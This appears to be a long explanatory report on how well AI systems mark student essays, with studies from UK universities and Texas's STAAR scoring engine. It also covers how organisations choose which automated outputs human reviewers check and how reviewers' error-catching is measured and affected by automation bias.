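The Cambridge-led OpRaise project's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, covers 761 psychology essays by 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. The students had submitted them all for formal assessment between 2022 and 2025. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on the essays, trying 27 prompts on each model and keeping the best.

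The AI and human marks fell in the same degree band (first, upper second and so on) for between 35% and 65% of essays. With the three models' marks combined, the figure was 63% at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. QWK was 0.61, 0.42 and 0.33 respectively. The researchers first suspected that the range of grades at each university explained the gap, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. In the full paper from October, Corsi and colleagues found that the mix of grades accounted for only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The models were less accurate on Manchester Metropolitan's essays even within the same band, and the researchers could not establish why.

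All three models pulled marks towards the middle. Where human marks for two essays differed by 10 points, the AI marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. The AI marks were close to the human marks for essays that people had marked between 60 and 64, but nearly 12 points too high for those below 50 and nearly 12 too low for firsts.

Some of this narrowing would happen with a second human marker too. Essays with very high marks include some whose first marker was generous, and a second marker would tend to mark those lower. If two human markers use the same spread of marks and their correlation is 0.47, the bottom of the range above, a 10-point gap in the first marker's marks becomes a 4.7-point gap in the second's. The models' gap of 3 points or less is still considerably narrower. Telling the models to stop bunching their marks did not make any of them more accurate. Stretching the marks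 afterwards restored the spread but increased the average error, because it also magnified the mistakes.

OpRaise also reported that the models were oversensitive to language, giving higher marks to longer essays and those with a wider vocabulary or more complex sentences. It described the links between these features and human marks as broadly negligible. In the October paper, however, length and vocabulary also predicted human marks, and only sentence complexity predicted AI marks but not human ones. The measured features of the writing, together with the university, still explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks, compared with 11.1% for human marks. Averaging three models exaggerates this contrast somewhat, but the figure was at least 32% for each model separately.

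In August 2026 Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, mainly from Cardiff and Melbourne, published a smaller test with a similar result in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They gave 50 first-year bioscience essays, chosen to cover a wide range of marks, to two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant. Each model marked the essays on seven criteria under four conditions: with the rubric alone, with the rubric but many essays in one chat, with examples of human marks, and with examples of human marks plus the markers' feedback.

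The human marks averaged 66.1, and the AI averages ranged from 3.6 points lower to 7.3 points higher. For individual essays, the AI's overall mark was anywhere from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it. The researchers' statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. Giving ChatGPT examples of human marking improved its marking only modestly and inconsistently. The AI averages were highest when ChatGPT marked essays one after another in the same chat with only the rubric, which is a good reason to test a system exactly as staff will use it. Only one person had marked each essay, so the study cannot show how far a second person's marks would have differed.

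Stronger models have appeared since both studies. In November 2026, Rangel and Davalos tested 22 models on essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748, against 0.745 between human markers, but it marked only 50 essays, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85. The 18 open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, marked 1,000 essays and reached 0.60 at best. All 18 bunched their scores, giving an average of 4.0 to essays that people gave the top score of 6. But length affected their scores less than it affected the human markers' scores, so oversensitivity to length is not a general trait of AI marking. A university considering a new model cannot assume that it has, or lacks, the weaknesses OpRaise found.

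### No More Marking's comparisons

No More Marking, a company that sells assessment services to schools, reports much better results with comparative judgement, in which a language model sees two pieces of writing and chooses the better one. It had first asked the model for numerical marks, but some of them seemed decisively wrong to the company, according to its *Can you find the AI howler?*. Software combines thousands of the model's choices into a scale. Teachers also judge some of the pairs, and across four large national assessments their choices matched the order on the AI's scale 80% to 85% of the time.

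These percentages are not comparable with OpRaise's, because a coin toss would match the teacher's choice half the time. Some pairs are also so close that either choice is reasonable, so here too, agreement between people is a better yardstick. Schools Week reported that in one trial the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. Human judges in the company's previous assessment of that year group had agreed with each other 87% of the time. This suggests the AI did slightly worse than another teacher would have.

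The company replies that the type of error matters more than the total. It reviewed the large disagreements with the schools, about one in a thousand judgements, and attributed every one to human error. By February 2026 it had assessed nearly half a million pieces of writing without finding a major error in the AI's judging, according to No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). It did find errors in the earlier step, where AI transcribes the handwriting. The transcription sometimes improved a pupil's work, which led to wrong judgements. These also count as AI errors for a school that buys the whole service.

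The company has a commercial interest in these findings. Independent reviewers who didn't know which choice was the AI's would provide stronger evidence. They would also need to examine some pairs on which the AI and the teacher agreed, because both can make the same mistake. Still, tired teachers make mistakes, and it is plausible that AI makes fewer. Comparing two essays also avoids having to place each one on a scale, which OpRaise's models did badly, although they were also poor at ranking Manchester Metropolitan's essays. No More Marking keeps people involved by giving them 10% of the judgements, enough for a person to see every script twice.

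### Whether agreement makes a mark valid

Ofqual would object to relying on these tests even if the results were excellent. In its working paper, Williamson argues that agreement with human marks does not establish validity, meaning that the marks measure what the assessment is supposed to measure. Agreement alone shows only that the system can predict the mark a person would give, which it may do from features that have little to do with the quality of the work.

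A scoring method can agree fairly closely with human markers and still be an unacceptable way to mark essays. Rangel and Davalos built a rule that scored essays by word count alone, using 100 human-marked essays to set the boundaries between scores. The rule's QWK was 0.688, higher than that of any of the 18 open-weight models and just short of the usual threshold.

How a system arrives at its marks matters even when its predictions are accurate, mainly because students adapt. Longer essays are often better, so a system that counts words works well until students find out and start padding. A test on old scripts cannot reveal this problem, because the students who wrote them were writing for human readers. Ofqual also requires exam boards in England to take account of all the admissible evidence in an answer, and a plausible mark does not prove that the system used all of it. Asking a language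 model for its reasons doesn't settle the matter, because its explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the mark.

Deployers can gather better evidence by altering students' answers and checking whether the marks change as they should. Researchers whom Williamson cites found that scoring systems based on BERT, an older language model, gave undeservedly high marks to answers with shuffled words and to nonsense written in complex language. Deployers can also compare the average gap between AI and human marks across groups of students, to check whether the system penalises those writing in a second language, for example.

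Some philosophers reply that this holds AI to an unfair standard, because human markers are opaque too. Nobody can inspect a lecturer's brain to see why an essay got 62, and the lecturer's own explanation may be a rationalisation. Williamson sets out this argument, which Zerilli and others made in 2019, and two answers to it. Maclure answers that people make important decisions within institutions, which have procedures designed to correct individual failings. In marking, these include training, standardisation and monitoring. Adams adds that we know the social norms that guide human decisions, which makes those decisions easier to understand than an AI system's.

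The reply is a good one to anyone who demands a complete explanation of every AI mark, since no human marker could give one. Maclure's answer doesn't rule out AI marking either, because an exam board could build procedures around an AI system too. Those procedures would have to be stricter, because one examiner's odd habit affects only the scripts that examiner marks, whereas a flaw in an AI system can affect every script in the country. A second AI system would not be an adequate check. Corsi and colleagues found that their three models, from three different companies, all erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent. The models also agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

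## Choosing which outputs a person checks

A deployer can estimate how often an AI system is wrong by testing it on a few hundred scripts, but can't know from the test which of next month's outputs will be wrong. If reviewers don't have time to check every output, the deployer needs a routing rule to choose which ones they check. Most are versions or combinations of the five below.

| Rule | What goes to a person | What it finds | What it misses |
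|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | Every output | Any error a reviewer can recognise | Errors that reviewers overlook |
| Random sample | A share drawn by chance | Every kind of error, in proportion to how common it is | Most individual errors |
| Low confidence | Outputs that the system rates as least likely to be right | Borderline and ambiguous cases | Confident mistakes |
| Unusual features | Cases unlike those the system learned from, such as very short answers or strange vocabulary | Cases the system can't handle | Mistakes on ordinary-looking cases |
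| Closeness to a decision boundary | Outputs where a small change would alter the result, such as a mark just below a pass | Small errors with large consequences | Large errors that land far from the boundary |

Low confidence and unusual features suggest where errors are likely, while closeness to a boundary shows where a small error would matter. If the pass mark is 40, one more mark would change the result for an essay on 39 but hardly matter for an essay on 55. Checking only the marks near a boundary works if the errors are small, but the models in the OpRaise study marked first-class essays nearly 12 points too low on average. An essay worth 75 might therefore get 63, in the upper-second band (60 to 69). A rule that sends marks within two points of a boundary to a lecturer would miss this essay, because 63 is three points from the nearest boundary.

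A rule that sends cases with unusual features to a person works only if the deployer knows in advance what could go wrong. An employer that uses software to score recorded interviews could have a person check every recording with poor sound. This would help an applicant with a broken microphone, but not one whose accent the software transcribes badly even when the recording is clear.

### A worked example

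Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers have time to check 2,000 of them and catch 70% of the errors they see. If they check a random 2,000, they will see about 100 errors and catch 70. Now suppose that 300 of the 500 errors are among the 2,000 outputs with the lowest confidence. If reviewers check those instead, they will catch 210 errors in the same time.

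| Rule | Outputs checked | Reviewer hours | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 10,000 | 833 | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Random sample | 2,000 | 167 | 100 | 70 | 430 |
| Low confidence | 2,000 | 167 | 300 | 210 | 290 |

Confidence routing takes about 48 minutes of reviewing for each error caught. Checking the other 8,000 outputs would catch 140 more errors but take another 667 hours, or nearly five hours for each additional error.

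Checking every output could give worse results than checking a fifth of them, because reviewers also spoil some good outputs. Suppose they spoil 2% of the good outputs they check. Of the 2,000 low-confidence outputs, 1,700 are good, so the reviewers spoil 34 and correct 210, a net gain of 176. If they check all 10,000, they spoil 190 and correct 350, a net gain of 160. The gain is smaller because only 2.5% of the other 8,000 outputs are wrong, so the reviewers spoil 156 of those and correct 140.

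This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of confidence routing because it assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on both groups. Outputs that are difficult for the system are often difficult for people too, so real reviewers would probably catch fewer of the 300 errors and wrongly change more of the good outputs in the same group.

The result also depends heavily on the figure of 300. If the system's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the lowest-confidence 2,000 will contain about 100 errors, and the rule will do no better than chance. If the system is confidently wrong about a whole class of cases, the rule may do worse than chance. A deployer who checks only low-confidence outputs cannot tell which of these is true.

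If the outputs are decisions on job applications, the 8,000 unchecked ones would still count as solely automated under the UK's draft guidance, however well the rule works.

### Why a random sample is still needed

If the deployer checks only the 2,000 low-confidence outputs, its reviewers might find errors in 210 of them, or 10.5%. Applying that rate to all 10,000 outputs would give an estimate of 1,050 errors, more than twice the real number. Assuming that the unchecked outputs are fine would miss the 200 errors among them. A random sample avoids both mistakes because every output has the same chance of selection. If reviewers find 70 errors in a random sample of 2,000, the observed error rate is 3.5%. If the deployer knows that they catch 70% of errors, it can estimate the true rate at about 5%.

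The random sample can be much smaller than that. Suppose the reviewers check the 1,800 outputs with the lowest confidence and a random 200 of the other 8,200. If errors are spread evenly through the low-confidence group, they catch about 193 errors instead of 210, but they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one error among outputs they would otherwise never check. I would be wary of any routing scheme that doesn't reserve some checks for a random sample of the higher-confidence outputs.

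If the random sample turns up no errors at all, a simple rule gives an upper limit on the error rate. Call the true error rate p. The chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time is therefore the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No errors in 300 random checks puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and no errors in 3,000 puts it below about 0.1%. The size of the batch hardly matters, so 300 checks reveal as much about 10 million outputs as about 10,000.

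The rule assumes that the reviewer would have recognised any error in the sample. A reviewer who catches only 70% of errors can find no errors in 300 outputs when the true rate is as high as 1.4%. The rule also applies only when the reviewer finds no errors. Four errors in 200 checks suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

### How Texas routes its pupils' answers

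Texas has combined several of these rules on a large scale since December 2023. Its state tests, called STAAR, ask pupils from grade 3 to high school for written answers. An automated scoring engine marks the answers in English first, while people score all the answers to the Spanish version. Scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, according to a state spokesperson quoted in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026).

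Texas says its scoring engine looks for patterns in answers that people have already scored, and so is not AI in the way ChatGPT is. Two education professors interviewed for The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026) disagree, one of them because the engine still learns from examples. Either way, Texas has to decide which of the engine's scores a person should check.

The most detailed account of the system is the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, in which Cambium Assessment, the company that runs the engine, evaluates its own product. It covers 9,690,388 answers to 24 reading and writing questions. Sixteen of the questions ask for short answers worth one or two points. The other eight ask for essays, with up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. The process has six steps:

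1. The engine scores every answer. Simple rules give zero to an answer that is blank, refuses the question, is mostly in Spanish or repeats the same text. Depending on the question, they also give zero to answers that are too short or mostly copied. No person sees any of these.
2. About a tenth of answers go to human scorers at random.
3. Answers with certain "condition codes", which mark unusual features, go to expert scorers. An answer may contain many words that the engine did not meet in training, or the engine may have given a very short essay a surprisingly high score.
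4. Answers in the lowest tenth for confidence also go to human scorers.
5. The human scorers don't see the engine's score, and theirs becomes the final one. Two people score each routed essay, and an expert decides if they differ by more than a point on either part. A quarter of the routed short answers get a second reader.
6. The state receives daily reports comparing the engine with the human scorers. Cambium then retrains the engine on part of the random sample and rescores every answer. Any answers that the new version flags go to people too.

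Human scorers who cannot see the engine's score act as second markers. They judge the answer afresh instead of approving or rejecting a proposed score.

According to the report's tables, 2,737,524 answers went to people, or 28.2%. The engine alone scored the other 71.8%. (The report's text gives 72.2%, which matches the share for short answers only.)

The retraining took place a few days after testing closed on 19 April 2024, although the report calls it "in-window". Cambium could use only the human scores that were ready by then, which for the grade 10 essay covered 2,515 essays, or 6% of the random sample. These early scores may not be typical of the rest. The report recommends getting human scores back sooner so that retraining can happen earlier. More recently, the state told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer if the engine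 doesn't match human scoring closely enough.

### Why a 10% threshold sent 16% to people

The engine's confidence score comes from a separate statistical model, which uses the engine's outputs to predict whether its score for an answer will match the final human score. Cambium fits this model on human-scored answers that the engine did not train on.

The scoring engine combines two models, each of which imitates one human reader, and adds their scores. In a hypothetical example, if both models give an essay a 90% probability of 2 points and a 10% probability of 1 point, a total of 4 has a probability of 81%. If both are split evenly between 1 and 2 points, the most likely total is 3, with a probability of only 50%. Low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

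In spring 2024, 16.4% of all answers went to people because of low confidence, although the threshold was 10%, mainly because two versions of the engine did the routing. The original and retrained versions each flagged the tenth of answers it was least confident about, and an answer flagged by either version went to a person. Together, the two lists could cover from 10% to 20% of the answers, depending on how much they overlapped.

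Overlap cannot explain the result for the grade 7 essay, however, where 24.3% of answers went to people for low confidence. At least one version of the engine must have flagged more than a tenth of the answers. Cambium had set the cut-offs on samples of answers, and the full set probably contained more difficult ones. A deployer that plans staffing around a percentile threshold should count how many outputs the rule sends to reviewers in the first few days.

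### How well the engine and the human scorers agreed

| Measure | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: exact agreement, engine and person | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers: exact agreement, two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers: QWK, engine and person | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Short answers: QWK, two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Essays: QWK, engine and person | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.38 to 0.76 |
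| Essays: scores at least two points apart, engine and person | 7% to 13% | 9% to 30% |

The figures for short answers are averages over the 16 questions, and those for essays are ranges over the two scores for each of the eight essays. In the random sample, every question met Cambium's targets. For short answers, the engine's exact agreement with people can be at most 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people, and its QWK at most 0.10 below. For essays, QWK must be at least 0.70. Among the low-confidence answers, 14 of the 16 essay scores fell below 0.70.

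The confidence model therefore finds answers on which the engine and people disagree. On short answers, they disagreed 27.5% of the time, about twice the 12.9% in the random sample. But two people also disagreed more often about these answers, 21.1% of the time compared with 15.2%. Some of the answers the model finds are hard to score, and a human score for one of them is more a second opinion than a correction. Rescoring an answer shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. A judge made a similar point in a court opinion quoted in the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

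By a rough calculation from the same averages, the low-confidence short answers contained only about a third of the engine's disagreements with people. Most of the rest were on answers that the engine scored with more confidence, so a confidence rule would miss them. Texas knows about them mainly because of its random sample.

The random sample is an imperfect test because Cambium had retrained the engine on part of it. Answers used to retrain the engine and check the new version made up 29% of the short-answer sample and 17% of the essay sample. Cambium held some of these answers out of training and tested the engine on them. On one grade 10 question, the engine missed the target on the held-out answers, with exact agreement of 77.0%, compared with 84.1% between two people. It met the target on the full random sample, with 79.5%. The held-out answers are also an imperfect test, because they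 came from data in which the two human readers had mostly agreed. A deployer that retrains a system on its reviewers' decisions should set aside a random sample that it never uses for training.

About 927,000 randomly chosen answers went to people, far more than Texas needed to estimate an overall error rate. But a sample that large lets the state check the engine on each question for each group of pupils. The engine missed a target on one of the eight two-point questions for boys and for pupils still learning English. It met every target for the other groups in the report.

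But the total amount of checking is based on a promise that people will score at least 25% of answers, not on an estimate of the number of errors. The report considers using only the retrained engine for routing, which would flag fewer answers. To stay at 25%, it suggests raising the confidence threshold or enlarging the random sample.

### The essays that nobody read

About 10% of the essays, or roughly 320,000, got zero under the simple rules in the first step, and no person read them. Essays of eight words or fewer made up 4.7% of the total. In another 3.9%, at least 80% of the text exactly matched the reading passage, the question or the instructions. In grade 3, the youngest group, nearly 16% of essays got zero under these rules.

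Most of these zeros were probably right, since eight words are too few for an essay. The copying rule is more doubtful. Human scorers have a code for essays with no original writing, but the engine's rule can also flag an essay in which a child copied a long passage and then added a few sentences of argument.

The random sample does not seem to cover these essays either. It contained 9.0% of all essays and 9.8% of all short answers. The simple rules gave zero to 10.0% of essays and 1.8% of short answers, so the sample matches what one would expect if Texas drew a random tenth of the rest. If it did, errors in the simple rules would never appear in the agreement figures, however large the sample. Having people check 3,000 of the zeros at random would solve most of this problem. If they agreed with every one, the error rate would be below about 0.1%, or some 320 essays. This would add very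 little work, since the state's scorers already read 2.7 million answers.

About 65,000 answers with unfamiliar vocabulary went to expert scorers, who gave zeros to 97% to 100% of them, depending on the question. Expert review was more useful for the roughly 30,000 essays where the engine's own scores looked odd. Only 8% of those essays in grade 3 and 48% in grade 6 got a zero for ideas, and the rest received a wide range of scores. The report suggests that Texas could stop sending people the answers with unfamiliar vocabulary. This seems reasonable on the evidence, as long as a few of those answers, chosen at random, still go to a person.

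### Pupils just below the line

Texas later added a rule for scores near a boundary. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored essays when a pupil's total is within one point of the next performance level, the Texas Education Agency (2026) told school districts. People do this rescoring, which Texas began before the law required it (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*). From the 2027–28 school year, state law will require it in the test that replaces STAAR, at no cost to schools (Texas Education Agency, *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

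The rule makes sense given how the engine performs. Even in the random sample, 7% to 13% of its essay scores were at least two points away from the human score, enough to move a pupil across a line one point away. David DeMatthews, a professor interviewed by The Austin Chronicle, points out that small scoring differences can also affect a school's rating or whether the state intervenes in a district. Schools could already ask for individual rescores, but an automatic rule also helps pupils whose schools don't ask.

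However, the rule covers only pupils just below a level. Suppose 1,000 pupils are one point short of a pass and another 1,000 have exactly enough points, and that a human reading would move 10% of each group across the pass mark. Rescoring only the first group turns 100 fails into passes and leaves 100 undeserved passes in place. The pass rate goes up even if the engine's scores were not too low on average.

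A state may reasonably prefer this if it considers a wrong fail worse than a wrong pass. A deployer that wants the most accurate results has to check both sides of the pass mark, which doubles the reading in this example. If it does so before releasing the results, it won't have to take back a pass it has already announced.

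## How often reviewers miss errors, and how to arrange the work

After a routing rule sends an output to a reviewer, the reviewer still has to notice any errors and object to them. Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which treats a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from good ones separately from the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before objecting. Two reviewers with equally good judgement can catch very different shares of the errors if one objects more readily.

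### Sensitivity and threshold

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good outputs they object to. A deployer needs to know both, because a reviewer who objects to everything has a perfect hit rate. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that tests of how well people check include true but surprising statements as well as errors.

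Imagine that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is. Wrong outputs tend to look worse than good ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the point at which an output looks bad enough for the reviewer to object. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

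The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. When c is 0, the reviewer misses wrong outputs at the same rate as they object to good ones. A higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to object.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, the reviewer objected to 60% of the wrong outputs and 4% of the good ones, and so added more errors than they removed. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(4%) is −1.75, the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is 2.0 and their criterion (c) is 0.75. With the same sensitivity, the reviewer could improve the results by objecting less often.

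The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If we count only the costs of mistakes, the reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a good one, where

β = (good outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The matching value of c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. If both mistakes are equally serious, β is 950 ÷ 50 = 19 and c is 2.94 ÷ 2.0 = 1.47. If a miss is ten times as serious as a false alarm, β is 1.9 and c is 0.32.

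| Threshold, with d′ = 2.0 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors corrected | Good outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own (c = 0.75) | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Best if both mistakes cost the same (c = 1.47) | 32% | 0.7% | 16 | 6 | 40 |
| Best if a miss costs ten times as much (c = 0.32) | 75% | 9% | 38 | 88 | 100 |

Reviewers who use the threshold that leaves the fewest errors still miss two thirds of the original ones. A low hit rate can therefore be a sensible response to rare errors, and a manager who sees only the hit rate might wrongly blame the reviewer for carelessness. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the deployer has to tell reviewers, who can't choose the right threshold without knowing how serious each kind of mistake is. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the deployer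 has to raise d′, for example by giving reviewers better evidence or more time.

(A perfect score on a short test breaks the formula, because z(100%) is infinite. A standard correction adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, so a reviewer who catches 5 errors out of 5 gets 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.)

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People are less likely to flag an error when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for a target missed it 7% of the time when it was present in 50% of searches, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

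*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were on average 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professional radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower, but the direction is consistent.

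These people were looking for objects in images, while most reviewers of AI output are reading, but the theory's reason for a higher threshold applies to both tasks. If an AI system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the deployer shouldn't assume that reviewers will still catch the same share of errors.

Adding reviewers may not reduce missed errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting makes misses more common when each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than catch it. For example, if each of three reviewers has a 49% chance of catching an error, the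 majority has a 48.5% chance.

A deployer can avoid this by letting any one objection trigger a second look. If the three reviewers err independently, at least one of them will object to 87% of the errors. But if each wrongly objects to 4% of good outputs, at least one will object to about 12% of them. In practice the three would catch fewer than 87% of the errors, because reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

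Feedback can raise or lower the threshold. Caruso and colleagues found that rare targets raised it more when people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because a long run of confirmed "nothing wrong" answers teaches people to expect nothing wrong. Epping and colleagues used feedback to lower the threshold in a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Everyone also got practice images with feedback. Participants who saw cancerous cells in half of their practice images missed fewer cancerous cells than those who saw them in 20%, but raised more false alarms.

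Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. With realistic feedback, groups of nine people answering yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When nine people gave probabilities and the researchers corrected statistically for their tendency to guess too low, the groups missed about 9% and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. An organisation with several reviewers per case could use this method, but it would need cases with known answers to calculate the correction.

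### What time pressure does

Reviewers who run out of time may approve outputs without opening them. Suppose the reviewer with a 60% hit rate and a 4% false-alarm rate examines only half the outputs and approves the rest unread. Both rates halve, to 30% and 2%, and measured d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.5. Telling this reviewer to be more suspicious will not help them catch errors in outputs they never open.

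The evidence on hurried review is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but the researchers found a rate of about 7% for automation bias, in which an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong AI one. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's number.

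Other experiments on time pressure have had different results. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits did not significantly change how much rare targets raised the threshold. Time pressure clearly lowers the hit rate when it stops people from looking at the evidence. Its effect on people who do look seems to depend on the task.

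### When the AI is usually right

If an AI system is right 95% of the time, the reviewer has good reason to require strong evidence before calling an answer wrong. But the reviewer usually sees the AI's answer alongside the case, and this can change how the case itself looks. A lecturer who has read the AI's comment that an essay "lacks a clear argument" may find the argument harder to see.

In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

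Reviewers trained in AI can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points on average.

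The researchers attribute this loss to automation bias, but their trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping the other group rather than bad advice misleading this one. The radiologists' experiment has the same weakness. A wrong suggestion does harm only if the person would have done better without it, which is why Rosbach and colleagues had their experts work alone first.

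Many experiments also use people with little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In many of the nine, paid online workers did unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did a realistic version of their own job found much weaker bias or none. A deployer should therefore not apply a figure from online workers to its own lecturers or recruiters, though busy professionals may also lack the time or incentive to check.

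*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many workplace systems let reviewers approve output with one click but require them to fill in a form to object.

### Whether people and AI do better together or apart

Reviewers can also trust an AI system too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. They compared two arrangements. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers calculated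 the alternative's results by combining judgements people had made without AI.

Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When people's own answers conflicted with correct AI advice, they adopted the advice only 34% of the time. With separate judgement, the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. The extra accuracy takes more work, since 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed the second person.

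Separate judgement works less well if the reviewer is there mainly to catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the person, people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time, while the independent second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The cases that mislead an AI system are often hard for people too. Separate judgement was 10.4 points more accurate on cases the AI got right and 11.9 points less accurate on cases it got wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Separate marking therefore suits a university that cares most about average accuracy. An employer that needs protection against the AI's worst mistakes has less reason to use separate judgement unless the second person is unusually good, since a strong performer in that role raised accuracy substantially in the data.

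AI help can also fail on the cases that a routing rule sends to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 cases on which an AI system had low confidence. The system got 76 of them wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the cases the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

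### Green's objection to oversight policies

Drawing on such evidence, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies therefore don't fix flawed systems. They also make those systems look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool without having to defend it, and can blame front-line staff when it fails.

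Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's proposal and reject it.

One reply is that Green overgeneralises from the experiments. How often people catch errors varies a great deal with expertise, incentives and design, and Berger and colleagues' participants rejected most of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own answers. If performance varies this much, an organisation can improve it.

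Another reply is that imperfect review may still be better than the alternatives. A reviewer who catches 40% of serious errors and rarely spoils good outputs prevents harm to the students and customers those errors would otherwise reach. Green would answer that this comparison leaves out the option of not using the system at all. The disagreement then depends on whether requiring a reviewer leads organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Laboratory experiments on error-catching cannot settle that question.

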